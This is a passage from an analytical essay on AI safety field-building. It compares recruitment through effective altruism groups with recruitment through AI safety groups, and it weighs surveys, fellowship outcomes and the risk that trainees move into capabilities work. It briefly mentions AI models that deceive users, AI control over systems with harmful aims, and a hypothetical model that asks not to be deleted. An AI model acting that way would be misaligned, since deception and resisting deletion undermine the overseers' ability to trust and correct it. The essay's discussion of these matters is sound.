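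In a separate study, about 1,200 British adults rated general ideas alongside particular causes, each with a description. They rated AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction highest. Effective altruism was only slightly behind, at about the same level as action on climate change. Longtermism was last by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that around 70% of people would choose the next lowest item, effective giving, over longtermism. People most wanted to learn more about catastrophic risk and AI safety. They were much less interested in learning about pandemic preparedness, possibly because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics.

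These results are a good reason not to open with longtermism, but a much weaker reason to avoid EA, which did nearly as well as AI safety. Rethink Priorities had set up prediction markets on six of the comparisons, and in four of them bettors favoured the wrong answer, so the results also don't support the idea that experienced people can guess which message will work. For example, bettors expected British adults to prefer EA to catastrophic risk reduction, and effective giving to AI safety.

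The wording of the descriptions may explain part of the gap. The longtermism description mentioned effects "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away", while the catastrophic risk description named pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities described the studies as pilots that could detect only fairly large differences, and planned to test more versions. Younger people liked longtermism somewhat more than older people did, but still not very much.

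Longer arguments may also work better than a single sentence. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) report three preregistered experiments in which the philosophical arguments behind longtermism made people more concerned about future generations and more willing to act for them. A student in an eight-week seminar is more like the people in these experiments than like someone rating a phrase in an online survey.

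None of these studies tracked participants' later careers. People can like an idea without ever working on it, and a field may gain more from a message that most people dislike but that strongly attracts fifty talented people. A better test would randomly invite half of a university's new students to an EA course and the other half to an AI safety course, then ask both groups five years later what they were doing.

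### Applications at MIT and elsewhere

The closest comparison comes from universities that had both kinds of group. Jeyapragasan reported that AI safety programmes at MIT received about five times as many applications as EA programmes in the year to mid-2023, although organisers had put similar effort into publicising each. The ratio was even higher among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students who had significant research experience or had done very well in international competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones.

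He believed the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly lower ratios. A reader at Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest in AI safety there, and noticed that the people who came to AI safety events mostly did not come to EA events. If that is generally true, the two kinds of group are not competing for the same students, and a university with only one of them fails to reach many people.

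The AI safety groups were also much better at attracting graduate students and professors, which Jeyapragasan attributed to their technical content. A professor of machine learning may have little reason to attend an introductory discussion about doing good, but might well attend a talk on how to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. The organisers also have to know the subject, which makes it easier for them to move into research later.

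A five-to-one difference is unlikely to be pure chance, but how far it applies elsewhere is much less certain. MIT is an unusually technical university, and the comparison dates from the year ChatGPT was released and FTX collapsed, which probably favoured AI safety. Nobody assigned students or organisers to the groups at random, so the AI safety programmes may have had better organisers. Jeyapragasan, who helped set up the MIT group, warned that it was too early to know whether promising applicants would go on to do useful work. He also thought that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to AI through EA and would not have joined an AI safety group at first.

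Some AI safety specialists shared his interest in separate groups. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at CEA, sent a survey to 54 experts and received 19 replies. A majority agreed that the top 20 universities should have separate groups for EA and AI safety, but were uncertain about the top 100, where capable organisers may be harder to find. Respondents working on AI governance felt especially strongly that AI safety should include many more people who were not interested in EA. The sample was small, and experienced CEA staff knew the people in it, so it probably leaned towards experts friendly to EA.

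### What five times as many applicants are worth

Suppose an AI safety programme gets 500 applicants and an EA programme gets 100. If 10% of the EA applicants end up in useful work, that makes 10 people. The AI safety programme matches that if 2% of its applicants do the same, and doubles it if 4% do. Because it has five times as many applicants, it produces fewer useful workers only if each applicant is less than a fifth as likely to become one.

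A fifth is a low threshold, particularly if the AI safety applicants have better technical skills. But some of them would have entered the field without the programme. If that is true of 12 of the 20, but only one of the 10 from the EA programme, the AI safety programme has added 8 people and the EA programme 9. Jeyapragasan raised this problem in 2023, writing that so much public discussion of AI might make outreach far less useful than it had been six months earlier.

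The answer also depends on what counts as useful. An EA applicant who went on to run a malaria charity would count for a donor with wide aims but not for one interested only in AI. Some people who join AI safety groups later take jobs making AI systems more powerful, which many in the field would count as a loss. One participant in the discussion below Jeyapragasan's post estimated that the groups contributed about one typical researcher to that work for every twenty they contributed to safety. Another thought the share was higher, and several knew people who had applied for both kinds of job or had taken jobs making AI more powerful when they couldn't find work in safety.

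### How people reached the field

Surveys of people already doing the work are another source of evidence besides applications. The most detailed come from Open Philanthropy, which paid for much of the recruitment. In late 2020 Rose surveyed 217 people for Open Philanthropy, most of whom worked on longtermist priorities or were interested in doing so. The typical respondent had first heard of EA or related ideas at 20, in about 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's analysis, a friend, relative or other personal contact had played some part in 36% of cases, but no single person had introduced more than two respondents. Others had found the ideas through the philosopher Peter Singer, 80,000 Hours, or *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that led many readers to LessWrong.

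The "related ideas" in this survey were mostly rationality and existential risk, so it doesn't divide people neatly between EA-first and risk-first recruitment. Some respondents had come across two of these sets of ideas separately and only later learned that they were connected. The EA Survey of the same year, which was open to anyone and had about ten times as many respondents, found a fairly similar mix of first contacts. But about 7% of its respondents had come through podcasts, compared with 2% of Open Philanthropy's, probably because Open Philanthropy had reached fewer recent arrivals.

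Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports answers to a question asking respondents to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers.

| Influence | People who named it, out of 329 | What it mainly introduces people to |
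|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | EA, existential risk or AI safety, depending on the group |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | Doing good through a career, with AI as the top problem |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | EA and its main causes |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | Clearer thinking and the danger from AI |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | EA and longtermism |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | Duties to distant strangers and to animals |
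| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | Existential risk and superintelligent AI |
| MATS | 6 | AI safety research |
| Online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 | AI safety |

EA organisations and authors appear far more often than programmes specifically about AI safety, but MATS and the online course were still new. The answers mostly reflect the years 2020 to 2022, when EA had many more groups and events. Bergal also warns that respondents came partly from organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and that they may have had Open Philanthropy's grantees in mind when answering its survey. The table combines everyone who works on catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether people in biosecurity took a different route from those in AI.

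Both surveys have a more basic limitation for answering Zabel's question. They cover only people who had already come to the attention of Open Philanthropy and its advisers. They leave out an engineer who would have been excellent at AI safety but left an EA meeting early and never came back, as well as most people who entered the field through an ordinary university department and had no contact with EA. Rose similarly describes the 2020 survey as mainly data about success stories.

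Reports on training programmes have the opposite gap, since they concentrate on where people ended up. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) found that 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were doing alignment research in a job, in an internship or independently, while only 1.4% were working on making AI more capable. Fewer than half of the alumni replied, and those with good news may have been more likely to. By 2026 MATS put the share of its alumni working directly in AI safety or security at about 80%. These are excellent results for people who reached MATS, but they don't show whether an EA group, an AI safety group or neither brought them there.

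Individual careers often mix the appeals. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants for AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours before university and then joined Oxford's EA group. Her friends there were already worried about AI, and she argued with them until she became interested herself. Adam Kaufman arrived at Harvard already thinking that superintelligent machines would be frightening, though he had assumed they would not come in his lifetime. He joined a reading group on AI safety, made most of his close friends there, and went on to work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Bergal chose these stories to illustrate successful recruitment, so they aren't typical. In both, though, meeting people who already took the problem seriously seems to have mattered most, and an EA group could provide this as easily as an AI safety group.

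Bergal's impression is that before 2023, many more of the people now doing important work in AI safety came through EA, and that it has since become more common to encounter AI safety directly. This shift fits what Zabel expected, but it would probably have happened to some extent even if organisers had changed nothing, because AI was in the news every day.

Now that more people are interested, each additional applicant also adds less. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows are expected to complete one in 2026. If an introductory course sends another hundred ordinary applicants to programmes like these,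 the programmes will reject most of them.

Yet many of the same fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they still can't find enough suitable applicants. The experts Justen and colleagues surveyed in 2023 most wanted information security specialists, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students. An appeal that attracts a few more such people could now be more valuable than one that attracts five times as many undergraduates.

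## How recruits' motives affect the work they do

A researcher leaving an AI safety fellowship might receive two offers. A company that builds the most advanced AI systems could pay her around $1 million a year including shares, MacAskill's estimate of what some employers give new safety researchers. A nonprofit that studies how leaders could use AI to seize power might pay a small fraction of that. She didn't need to be an altruist to enter the field, but her motives could easily decide which job she takes. They could also affect whether she speaks up when her employer cuts corners, and whether she drops a project that is going well but no longer seems useful.

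### The case for a moral community

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, thinks organisations focused on AI should keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the EA community. She wrote *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) as a memo for a meeting of people who coordinate EA's work. It gives her own view rather than her employer's, though it influences what her team does. For her, making AI go well includes keeping AI under control, preventing power grabs, and deciding how to treat AI systems that might have minds.

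Koehler's argument starts from the lack of a settled plan. She compares the effort to a startup that is still testing products, not a factory that only needs more workers. AI-enabled power grabs, for example, became a common concern only recently, and researchers are still defining the problem. People doing this work therefore have to keep checking whether it helps and change it when it doesn't. If AI progress speeds up, they will have to do so faster and with less guidance from institutions. Koehler accepts that research agendas have started to take shape in some areas, such as rules on AI chips, but thinks people are still mostly working out what to do.

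She also expects AI to raise moral questions that ordinary morality doesn't answer, such as whether AI systems should have rights and whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. Money, politics and fashion will pull people towards other goals. A moral community can help them resist by admiring those who do what is right instead of what is profitable or prestigious.

A critic could reply that people often behave well without explicit talk of morality. Koehler thinks this works best in familiar situations, where long experience has shaped people's habits. A nurse knows not to falsify a patient's records without consulting a moral theory. Nobody has comparable experience with deciding whether a company may delete an AI model that has output a request not to be deleted, so people would have to work out what is right and then act on the answer.

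Finally, she argues that EA comes closest to what is needed. Its members ask an open question, how to do the most good, so they keep renegotiating their methods and goals. They have also produced new moral ideas, including concern for invertebrate welfare and taking a well-paid job to give much of the salary away. She considers the rationalists equally flexible but more interested in reasoning well than in doing good. The professional AI safety community concentrates on concrete work and seems to her less inclined to go back to first principles. A new movement built around AI might suit the purpose better than EA, but she expects it would take a long time to build and would probably fail.

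She also mentions the option of bringing more moral reasoning and flexibility into the AI safety community itself, which would appeal to a funder who prefers AI safety groups. Someone could accept everything she says about motives and still choose this over paying for EA groups, though Jeyapragasan's experience with AI safety groups suggests it would take some effort.

How much her argument matters also depends on the job. An engineer who protects a company's servers from thieves has a fairly clear task, and altruism adds little except a reason to turn down better-paid work. Someone choosing which risks a new institute will study has much less guidance.

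### Whether EA teaches people or selects them

EA courses might make people more thoughtful, or they might mainly attract people who already are. One commenter on Koehler's draft thought EA outreach helped by filtering for people who liked EA concepts, connecting them, and letting newcomers learn quickly from that network. The commenter thought teaching the concepts achieved little by itself and worked only on people who were already halfway to being EAs. The reply was that 80,000 Hours often does more than filter, by strengthening people's inclination towards EA or spreading the ideas more widely.

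If EA mostly selects people, it is mainly useful to AI safety as a signal of their motives. Noah Birnbaum, another reader, argued that people may join AI safety for status or future power, perhaps without realising it. Someone who first spent years in EA and showed a willingness to change causes is less likely to have these motives. He called this substantial but imperfect evidence. It would weaken if employers started to rely on it, because ambitious applicants would then have a reason to spend a year in an EA group.

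If EA teaches people to think differently, AI safety courses could copy the lessons. A researcher could look into whether it does by giving students an unfamiliar problem before and after an EA course, and giving the same problem to similar applicants the course had no room for. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence of that kind.

A commenter on MacAskill's essay described a university where the AI safety group was far more serious than the EA group. Its members thought about the ideas between meetings and changed their career plans, whereas the EA group attracted people who mainly liked discussing ideas. But the AI safety group's leaders, at least at first, had EA values or close ties to EA. EA may have shaped those leaders very well while doing much less for the students who later joined the EA group.

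### Whether EA-minded people do better work in AI safety

MacAskill goes further than Koehler. He writes that, even for AI safety alone, "EA-types are way more valuable" than technical alignment researchers from outside EA. He uses "EA-types" to mean people who care a great deal about what is true, pay attention to the scale of a problem, and will make personal sacrifices.

He thinks this is because the most valuable work often comes from understanding the whole situation and noticing something important that almost nobody is doing. His examples are information security and AI control, which develops ways to use an AI system safely even if it has harmful aims. He also mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave up a large part of his family's wealth so he could speak freely.

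The published evidence is thin. MacAskill says that many of his examples are sensitive and that he did not have permission to discuss them. He instead quotes a list of thirteen prominent people that Caleb Parikh had posted under Koehler's memo. It includes Nanda, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Parikh first warned of selection bias, because he knows a lot of EAs, but MacAskill's quotation starts after the warning. Parikh also did not think that all thirteen were doing work of the highest value. He thought it possible that EA attracted such people in its early years but no longer can.

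Everyone on the list had posted or commented on the EA Forum, so it can't show how many equally valuable people never used the Forum. The people who entered the field first have also had the most time to become prominent. If 90 of a field's first 100 researchers came from EA, and one in ten of each group became well known, nine of the well-known researchers would be from EA and one from elsewhere. An observer might conclude that EA produces better researchers, even though both groups had done equally well.

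Also, no one counts the EA-minded researchers who achieved nothing or did harm, though a fair comparison would include them. Parikh himself wrote that some EAs had made the risk from AI much worse.

Other readers questioned what Parikh was counting. One pointed out that the people with the most influence over AI build models at the leading companies and mostly don't share EA values. Parikh answered that he meant people who had made things better. Another reader replied that if the best areas are the research institutes that EA advisers steer people towards, it isn't surprising that EAs work there.

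Nanda's place on Parikh's list also complicates the argument for a longtermist movement, because Nanda does not really think of himself as a longtermist. Parikh said he was describing values rather than labels. The list is therefore better evidence for habits such as attention to scale than for concern about the distant future, and people can learn those habits outside EA.

Some people with a wider view of the field agree with MacAskill. Eli Rose, who makes grants to both EA and AI safety groups, believes that EAs in AI safety still achieve more per person, for instance by starting new lines of research. He has seen many EAs and non-EAs in the field, though he also says that EA motivates his own work. Ben West gave rough numbers in a comment on Koehler's memo. In his experience, EAs usually made up less than 25% of the teams that deal with misuse at frontier companies, but more than 80% of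 the people on the least glamorous AI safety projects he had worked on. This pattern fits Koehler's argument more closely, because it concerns willingness to give up pay and status. However, West had joined these projects himself, and small projects often recruit through friends.

### How a field can lose its aim

A field can change direction even if nobody in it decides to. Matt Reardon's essay *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* (May 2025) describes how this might happen to AI safety. An organisation that wants to prevent human extinction needs influence, so it starts working on smaller problems that officials already care about. It hires people with conventional credentials and avoids moral language that might put them off. The organisation hopes to use its influence on the largest risks later, but by then its staff may care mostly about the smaller problems.

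Reardon admits that the strategy works in the short run, since organisations that have moderated their message now have better staff and more connections. He also says there is no crisis and most of the compromises seem reasonable so far. He worries that people gradually come to value the means more than the end, much as someone can decide that a certain house will make them happy and then forget about happiness while trying to buy it.

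His main example is BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety course. Its most accessible reading on risks covered discrimination, copyright, privacy and faults in self-driving cars before it reached the dangers he considered most serious. He had met people who completed the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. A few conversations can't show what most students learned. BlueDot has also added other material since then, and by October 2025 it had a course on AGI strategy with readings on AI-enabled coups, which MacAskill welcomed. Reardon also opens with a retreat where hardly anyone seemed to know EA's basic ideas, but he says he fictionalised it, so it illustrates his worry but isn't evidence for it.

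In a comment on the essay, Will Aldred described three ways in which the search for influence could go wrong:

- People keep the original goal but put it off. A policy institute could spend years building up contacts, always expecting them to be more useful next year, and miss the period when it could have made a difference.
- Small compromises change what people want. An adviser who spends years with officials may come to believe that beating China matters most. An institute may hire experts with other priorities, after which the staff most worried about extinction dislike the change and leave, which speeds it up.
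- People start to seek approval from a different audience. EAs admire those who are frugal and work on the biggest risks, so even someone who mainly wants admiration has a reason to do useful work among them. Elsewhere, the same person may win more of it by launching a better product or joining a popular controversy.

Aldred said he was caricaturing somewhat and had no real idea which was most common, though he suspected the last. If he is right, regular contact with other people who care about the goal may protect a researcher better than any course she took as a student. Reardon similarly complains that senior people no longer come to EA conferences or speak to student groups about basic questions.

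A moral community can reward the wrong things too. Reardon wrote that AI safety workers should treat feeling distant from vegans as a warning sign. One reader strongly disagreed, calling veganism one of the least cost-effective ways to help and EA's interest in it moral signalling.

People with excellent motives can also stop asking whether their work is useful. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, one reader complained that many people compare causes carefully, choose AI safety, and then never compare research projects within it. The reader's example was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks produce their answers, which was still receiving a lot of money despite serious doubts about how much it would reduce existential risk. Researchers have since changed course somewhat. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview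 with Ryan Kidd of MATS, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast referred to a recent turn towards more pragmatic interpretability.

### From safety training to capabilities work

Safety research calls for many of the same skills as capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. A programme that trains people for safety research therefore also prepares them for capabilities work. Kidd accepted this as a real concern in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023).

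When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their résumés, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that they had gotten a reference from a mentor. A company hiring people to build more powerful models would value all of these.

How many such recruits a programme can produce and still be worthwhile depends on how much harm each one does. In 2023 Jeyapragasan guessed that field-building could be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten typical capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. He reasoned that AI was already attracting so much interest that a few more people would hardly speed it up. A reader of his post suggested instead that programmes should at least not worsen the existing ratio, which the reader put at about twenty capabilities researchers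 to one safety researcher. If there were 20,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, one more safety researcher would enlarge the safety field by 0.1%, while one more capabilities researcher would enlarge the capabilities field by 0.005%.

If student groups produced twenty safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, as estimated earlier, they would easily meet either standard. But the person who made that estimate gave a range of ten to fifty and did not really trust the numbers. All these ratios also refer to typical researchers, and one exceptional recruit could found a company or invent a technique that mattered more than hundreds of ordinary careers. Some people think early efforts to interest people in existential risk contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they are right, those efforts may already have done more harm than good.

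Better data have appeared since, though only for selective fellowships. Christopher Clay examined 647 alumni profiles from nine of them, including MATS, for *Where do AI safety fellows go?*

| Data | People covered | Working in AI safety | Working on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 alumni | 78% | 1.4% |
| MATS figures for people who finished before 2025 | Number not given | 80% | Roughly 10% |
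| Clay's count, 2025 | 647 alumni of nine fellowships | About 80% | About 4.5% |

The capabilities figures aren't directly comparable. The 10% is derived from a ratio MATS gave separately: eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. Clay's 4.5%, around 30 people, is his estimate of how many worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, and some of their jobs may have had no effect on capabilities.

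The 1.4% in the 2024 survey was one person. MATS later described three alumni who had chosen the capabilities category, two of whom had replied too late for the statistics. Including them would have raised the share to about 4%. The three were doing very different work despite choosing the same category. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Another combined pretraining with alignment there, and the third was helping to start companies intended to improve AI safety.

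Clay used LinkedIn profiles, which he thought covered between a third and a half of all alumni, and classified jobs partly by using AI tools and his own quick judgement. One reader noticed that he had found only 218 MATS alumni when MATS reported 446, and suspected that people who had left the field were less likely to list the programme. If every missing person had left, only 27–40% of all alumni would still work in AI safety. The true figure is probably much higher, but 80% is likely too high. Most of those Clay found in AI safety worked for nonprofits, so these fellowships do not mainly supply staff to AI companies.

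Anthropic's own fellowship has closer ties to a frontier company. More than 40% of its first cohort later joined Anthropic full-time.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, replied to Koehler by calling EA's work on AI safety "a talent program for Anthropic". She thinks that when the most admired people in a community work for AI companies, younger members become afraid to oppose those companies. David Manheim, another reader, agreed that belonging to one community of friends had made people less willing to fight the companies. If Elmore and Manheim are right, the admiration that Koehler hopes will help people resist money and prestige can also draw them towards a prestigious employer.

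Someone who thinks Anthropic's safety researchers make AI less dangerous will count their jobs in the employment figures as successes, while Elmore sees many of them as part of the problem. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people preferred when comparing its earlier ones. Researchers intended it to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped start the ChatGPT boom. Kidd was evenly divided on whether the work had sped up AI unnecessarily, since he thought someone else would soon have done it.

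None of these datasets records why people entered the field, so they can't show whether altruists are more likely to turn down capabilities jobs. A funder would most need to know that to use the data in this debate.

### Professional norms and outside scrutiny

Professions keep people's work honest regardless of why they joined. A good reviewer checks an experiment the same way whether the researcher wants to save humanity or get promoted. Transformer suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual world outside it. An academic who commented on MacAskill's essay was glad that more EA writing now appears in magazines and journals, partly because editors examine it more closely. Recruits from outside EA also bring expertise that the movement lacks. For example, a security engineer may know how spies would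 steal an AI model even if she has never thought about future generations.

Altruism can also distort judgement. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, regards unusually strong altruism as a sign of overconfidence in philosophy, which would be dangerous in a field that depends on solving philosophical problems. Dai also feared that people whose jobs and status depended on their proposed solutions would find it harder to admit that the problems were too difficult to solve without a long pause in AI development. Another commenter, who studies how humans might gradually lose influence to AI, thought EAs tended to see these problems in terms of individuals and consequences, and so could miss changes in culture and institutions. The commenter would probably have refused an offer of twice as many colleagues if they all had that outlook. MacAskill replied to Dai that EA should not be the main centre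 for such work, but that almost nobody else was currently doing it.

Moral language does not guarantee good conduct either, as Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX showed. Charlie Guthmann, who helped run Northwestern University's EA group, complained in a comment on the same essay that EA still had no formal way to hold its members accountable. He was angry that the founders of Mechanize, an AI company, had in his view benefited from EA and now wanted faster AI progress, while he could not even cast a token vote against them. In early 2023, some EAs said that others shared their criticisms of the movement but kept quiet for fear of losing jobs, grants and invitations.

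Moving to a cause-specific field would not remove this pressure. AI safety also has a few large funders and many overlapping friendships, so a young researcher who criticises a well-known organisation may be criticising a future employer. Universities and government agencies could give critical researchers somewhere else to work.

Professional checks are also weakest in the newest fields. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but they rarely ask whether the researcher should have worked on a different problem. MacAskill most wants EAs to take up subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the risk of AI-enabled coups, which offer few jobs and almost no established training. One commenter was reluctant to send more people into these subjects for this reason. With so few mentors and so little feedback, even thoughtful newcomers could steer a new field in a bad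 direction, and the mistake might go unnoticed for years.

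## Changing causes when the evidence changes

A donor who funds an AI safety group today is assuming that AI safety will still be one of the best problems for its members to work on in ten years. Funding an EA group relies less on this assumption, because its members have some practice in comparing problems and some of them may switch if another problem later seems more important. Economists call this kind of benefit option value, the added value of being able to change a decision after learning more.

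A foundation can move its money to another cause quickly by approving different grants next year. People are slower to move because they have skills, friends and reputations in one field, and they may never hear the arguments for leaving it.

### The case for mixing causes

Zach Robinson gave this benefit as one reason for committing CEA to the principles-first approach in 2024. He argued that people working on different causes exchange useful ideas when they belong to the same community. AI safety advocates, for example, have asked experienced animal advocates for advice on regulation and on campaigns to get companies to adopt voluntary safety measures. Robinson thinks the two groups would probably not have worked together without EA.

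Robinson also argued that people with shared values can persuade one another to change cause, citing himself as an example. A friend spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA. Robinson was unconvinced and came to see the subject as a delusion of privileged people in the technology industry. He later joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted a career that helped others as much as possible, and worked on global health and farm animal welfare. There he spent many hours talking with people who disagreed with him about AI but were often vegans who gave 10% of their income to the global poor. He now takes AI safety very seriously. In his view, a campaign against malaria does not similarly push its supporters to ask whether malaria is the right problem.

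This is one person's history, and Robinson accepts that some people are bored by philosophy but excited by a particular cause. For wider evidence, he cites a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed cause since joining EA, and infers that thousands of people have probably done so.

### What the 42% figure measures

The figure comes from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, which asked people whether they now prioritised a different cause than when they first became involved. Of the 1,944 who answered, about 810 said yes. They had been in EA for 3.6 years on average. Most of them described their original cause, and 57% of those who did named global poverty. When Rethink Priorities asked everyone to pick one broad cause, 53% of those who had changed chose the long-term future, a category that included reducing existential risk.

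Many EAs do change their minds about causes within a few years. But the survey question was about opinions, not work. Someone who came to believe that AI mattered more than malaria would count as having changed even if she kept her job at a malaria charity. Also, nobody asked AI safety researchers outside EA the same question, so the figure can't show that a general movement makes people more flexible than a field does.

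It is even harder to tell whether the moves were improvements. The people who moved presumably thought they were, but a donor who cares most about global health might look at the same figures and see a cause with good evidence steadily losing talented people to causes with much less.

Only 16% of those who chose global poverty in 2019 had changed cause, compared with 55% of those who chose the long-term future. People who described themselves as highly engaged in EA were also more likely to have changed. They may have met better arguments as they became more involved, or adopted the opinions of people they admired. The moves were at least fairly scattered. Among people who had started with global poverty, AI was the most common new priority, but most who switched chose something else.

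Newer data on individuals changing cause are scarce. A 2021 post, *Survey Proposal Cause Area Switching*, suggested a dedicated survey of why people change cause, which its author believed would be new. Later editions of the EA Survey mostly report how highly people rate each cause. Moss and Schmiess, in *EA Survey 2020*, found that support for global poverty had fallen since 2015 while support for AI safety and animal welfare had risen, but they warned that this might reflect who had left. For example, if a group has 60 members who favour global poverty and 40 who favour the long-term future, and 30 of the 60 leave, support for the long-term future rises from 40% to 57% without anyone changing their mind.

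Some evidence suggests this has happened. In the 2019 survey, disagreement about causes was the second most common reason people gave for losing interest in EA. One reader of the 2020 results knew many people who had drifted away because they thought the movement was replacing concrete benefits with motivated speculation.

In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024*, AI risk tied with global health as the top priority, and animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time. Respondents also agreed, on average, that they had learned a lot from EAs with different priorities. This supports Robinson's claim about exchanging ideas, though the statement is easy to agree with.

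A smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24 gives a better idea of how attached members are to particular causes. In *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024), most respondents said EA's principles had mattered more than its causes in drawing them in. But only 57% thought it at least probable that they would have joined if EA had done little on the cause they cared about most, and about 31% thought they probably wouldn't have. That last group may be no easier to redirect than the members of a cause-specific field.

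### A simple model of the option

A small model helps to show how much this flexibility could be worth. Everyone begins in the cause that now looks best. Let *q* be the chance that another cause overtakes it, and *s* the share of people who then move. Working on the best cause is worth 1 per person, and staying in the old cause after it has been overtaken is worth *v*. The expected value of each recruit is then:

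(1 − *q*) + *q*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*v*]

The first part covers the case where nothing changes. The second covers the case where another cause becomes the top priority, and averages over the people who move to it and those who stay.

We assume that half of a general movement's members would switch causes if a better one appeared, but only a tenth of a field's members would. These shares are guesses. The 42% figure isn't an estimate of *s*, because it doesn't measure how people respond when a better cause actually appears.

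| Chance of being overtaken (*q*) | Value of staying (*v*) | Value per movement recruit | Value per field recruit | Extra recruits per dollar the field needs to match the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.865 | 0.757 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.433 | 58% |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0.700 | 0.460 | 52% |

In the first case, building the field is the better investment if it recruits over 14% more people per dollar. The threshold rises to 58% if the leading cause is likely to be overtaken, and to 52% if staying in the field does as much harm as the best work does good. That could happen if a line of safety research turned out mainly to help companies build dangerous systems faster.

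These thresholds are fairly low. If a fifth of the AI safety programmes' 400% lead in applications at MIT carried through to careers, building the field would be the better choice in all three cases. But if *q* is 0.7 and *v* is −1, each field recruit is worth −0.26, so a larger field does more harm, while a movement recruit is still worth 0.3.

The movement's advantage per recruit equals *q* times the difference in *s* times (1 − *v*). If its members are no more willing to change causes than anyone else, the advantage is zero however uncertain the future is. Most of the argument about option value therefore depends on the difference in *s*, which nobody has measured.

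The model also assumes that people stay just as effective when they switch causes. An AI researcher who switches to pandemic preparedness may need years to become as useful as she was before. If people who move achieve only 0.6 instead of 1, the first threshold drops from 14% to 8%. Nick Laing, a frequent commenter on the EA Forum, raised this concern in a reply to MacAskill's essay. He pointed out that organisations take years to build, and wanted EAs to be careful about urging experienced people to move to the next idea. Another reader, Chris Leong, had once shared this concern but found it less of a problem in practice than he had expected.

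The model also assumes that people move only when they should. They might instead move because a new cause is fashionable, and a movement with a high *s* would suffer more from this. The model starts with everyone in the leading cause, whereas real EA groups give up some value now to have people in other causes already. A funder could also respond to a change by recruiting new people into the new cause and leaving existing specialists where they are, which the model omits. Finally, the model leaves out timing, but an option that becomes useful in twenty years is worth little to someone who expects the important decisions to come in five.

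### The risk of fixing the message too early

The most familiar argument for staying flexible comes from EA's history. After Zabel proposed opening with existential risk instead of EA, a commenter called OllieBase asked what would have happened if EA had settled on its message in the early 2010s. Organisers could have said that the best charities are extraordinarily effective, that giving to them is a clear opportunity to do good, and that nobody needed to learn about expected value or careful research to act. That pitch would have been simple and largely true, but it would have attracted people who wanted to donate and given them little reason to look further, so the movement might have taken much longer to prioritise existential risk.

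The example mainly persuades people who think the move to existential risk was correct. It also doesn't show that people would otherwise have missed AI risk, since the rationalist community was already discussing it. A narrower EA might have joined that work later, with fewer people and less money.

Zabel had anticipated the general objection in her memo. She agreed that EAs were still very uncertain about strategy, but thought they were unlikely to stop believing that transformative technology could plausibly come soon and was important enough to justify a strong focus on existential risk. In the model, this means a low *q*. If the chance of being overtaken is only 5%, the field needs less than 2% more recruits per dollar to match the movement. OllieBase partly accepted this answer, since many EAs had prioritized these risks for some time and seemed likely to continue.

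Zabel wrote that EAs might conclude that the welfare of digital minds (AI systems with experiences of their own) mattered more than preventing AI from escaping human control, and that the two goals might conflict. Someone recruited only to protect humanity would then be less useful to an altruist than someone who also cared about the AI systems. She thought this possibility was worth watching but did not outweigh the case for talking more about risk.

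Jelle Donders, another reader, argued that people looking for the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it seems to be that problem, while people who joined only to reduce existential risk would not have the same reason to leave if another problem came to seem more important. Donders also feared that a movement built around risk could become more dogmatic, because its members would compare their cause with others less often.

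### MacAskill's third way

Priorities can also shift to a neighbouring problem without anyone deciding that AI matters less. In October 2025 MacAskill argued that EA was failing to respond to a shift of this kind. Besides those who were content to let EA fade, he had met people who wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving. He proposed a third way, in which EA would keep its existing causes but also take on the task of making the transition to a society with AGI go well. His illustrative list of causes included these:

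| Area | The kind of problem people would work on |
|---|---|
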